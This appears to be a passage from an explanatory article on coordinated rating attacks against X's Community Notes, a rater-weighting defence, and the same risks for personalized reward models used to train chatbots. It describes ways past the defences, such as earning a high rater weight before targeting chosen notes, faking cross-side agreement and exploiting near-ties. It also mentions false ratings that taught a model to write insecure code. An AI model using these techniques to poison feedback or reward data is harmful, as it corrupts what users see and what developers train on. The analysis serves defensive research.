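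X has a filter that should catch such raters. It removes anyone whose ratings match the final status of notes less than two-thirds of the time. This works while attackers are rare, but a large enough group changes the final statuses, so its members appear accurate.

Truong and colleagues' attack used a fifth of all raters, far more than the handful of accounts in Selvam and colleagues' attack, because the attackers were trying to suppress every helpful note on one side and couldn't choose which notes to rate. The average note in the simulation had 92 ratings, so the attackers supplied about 18 of them. An attacker who can concentrate on a single note needs far fewer accounts.

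### Giving reliable raters more weight

In the standard algorithm, a careful rater has no more influence on a note's intercept than a careless one with the same position. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add one number for each rater:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u × f_n

The new number, ρ_u, measures how closely a rater's past ratings follow the quality of notes once the algorithm has removed the effects of viewpoint and generosity. It starts at 1, which reproduces the standard algorithm, and falls towards zero for raters who always vote with one side, rate at random or call everything helpful. The algorithm learns ρ_u together with the other numbers, so it needs no outside source of correct answers.

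Suppose that, after these adjustments, ten honest raters give a note 0.6 and five attackers give it −0.4. Without shrinkage, the standard algorithm takes the average, 0.27. If the attackers have a ρ of 0.5 and the honest raters a ρ of 1, the new estimate is

(10 × 1 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.5 × 0.4) / (10 × 1² + 5 × 0.5²) = 0.44

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On notes that eventually received many ratings, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy as the standard algorithm. But they measured accuracy against each model's own later estimate, so this test wouldn't detect a model whose estimates quickly converged on the wrong value. In simulated data where the true quality was known and half the raters were unreliable, the new method's error was 37% lower.

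In one robustness test, the researchers simulated attackers by replacing the ratings of 1,000 to 100,000 real users with partisan, random or always-positive ones. A randomly chosen attacker had a lower ρ than a randomly chosen honest rater about 96% of the time. With 1,000 attackers, ρ averaged 0.48 for attackers and 1.00 for honest raters.

In a harder test, each of 100 groups gave low ratings to highly rated notes from the other side. The table shows the average squared change in the targeted notes' standardized scores.

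| Attackers per group | Standard algorithm | With rater quality | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8.2% |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 28.9% |
| 40 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 38.8% |
| 80 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31.4% |

The method helped at every group size but didn't stop the attacks. Groups of 80 still moved notes further under the new method than groups of 20 did under the standard one. The results don't include how many notes would have lost their helpful status.

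Goyal and colleagues state that their method isn't strategyproof. An attacker could rate honestly for a while to earn a high ρ, then use it against a few chosen notes. In the example above, if the attackers had earned a ρ of 1, the estimate would fall back to 0.27. A large group could also change the quality scores that the algorithm uses to judge raters. The attackers in Truong and colleagues' simulation defeated X's filter this way.

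The test of coordinated raters covered groups from one side, not accounts that fake agreement across sides. Rater weighting might do little against these fake accounts, because they rate most notes as an honest person plausibly would and so might keep a normal ρ. Nobody has tested rater weighting against them.

Another objection is that the method could reward conformity. Goyal and colleagues reply that the factors already account for political disagreement, and that an expert who spots a flaw will gain influence once other raters recognize it. This reply is less convincing when the other raters never recognize the flaw. Hao and Duan's method for weighting drivers avoided this problem because road sensors eventually revealed the right answer, but Community Notes has no equivalent.

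### The same mathematics in reward models

If a user compares two notes, n and n′, instead of rating them separately, the global mean and the user's generosity cancel out. The difference between the two predicted ratings is

(i_n − i_n′) + f_u × (f_n − f_n′)

The Community Notes model is a personalized reward model with two features. Every user has a weight of 1 on the first feature, the note intercept, and a personal weight, f_u, on the second. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) similarly splits reward models into what users' preferences have in common and where they differ. *LoRe* (2025) learns from a sparse table of comparisons, much as PReF does.

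Both kinds of system infer a person's position only from their answers, so a person can appear to hold almost any position by choosing answers that fit it. In PReF this does little harm, because a new user's false position affects only the responses that user receives. It becomes a problem if a developer uses positions to decide whose support counts, for example by training a shared model on responses that people with very different weights both like. Coordinated accounts could then fake agreement among people with different views about a response, as they can about a note.

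*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes training a language model to write notes using scores from a reward model. The reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a note and combine the predictions into an expected note intercept. X has since introduced AI note writers. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), contributors guide one of them partly through its training, and human raters still decide which AI-written notes X publishes. Fake agreement in the training data could influence notes that nobody has rated yet, though no study has measured this.

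Reward models also usually have more features than the single factor in Community Notes. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, used six or eight in PReF. Selvam and colleagues considered adding factors to Community Notes as a defence but warned that the algorithm might then favour agreement between people who differ in their taste in humour or tone. A chatbot's features may measure those same differences. A developer who wanted agreement across political lines would have to make sure that the features captured political differences.

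### Why the numbers do not carry over

The figure of fewer than 10 ratings depends on each note having its own intercept and factor. The Community Notes algorithm fits these mainly to that note's ratings, so a few extra ratings can change them a lot. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a reward model in which a neural network computes every response's features from its text. In such a model, ten ratings of one response would probably have less effect on that response, because the network also fits many other ratings. But any effect could spread to similar responses, as it did when false ratings taught a small model to write insecure code.

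Chatbot companies also keep their ratings and user weights private, so an attacker can't look up the positions of their own accounts, as they can on X after 48 hours. They could still learn something by watching how the chatbot's replies to each account change. But this secrecy also prevents outside researchers from doing a study like Selvam and colleagues'.

On X, an attacker knows the score a note needs and can see when it succeeds. A reward model has no published threshold, and training on its scores usually changes responses gradually. But a system that always shows the highest-scoring response has a hidden threshold wherever two responses are nearly tied. A small change in a feature could then change what many users see, though an attacker would have trouble finding these near-ties in advance.

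How much control raters have over what they rate may matter most. Ordinary chatbot users, like the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis*, can concentrate their ratings on a chosen target, but paid raters with an assigned list can't. A company could adapt X's filter by asking randomly chosen users to compare responses on a subject and checking whether their answers agree with the voluntary ratings. Meta's comparison of two reward models is a similar precaution, but a random sample would be a better check against a feedback campaign because it would reflect the tastes of the same population without letting the campaign choose where to vote.
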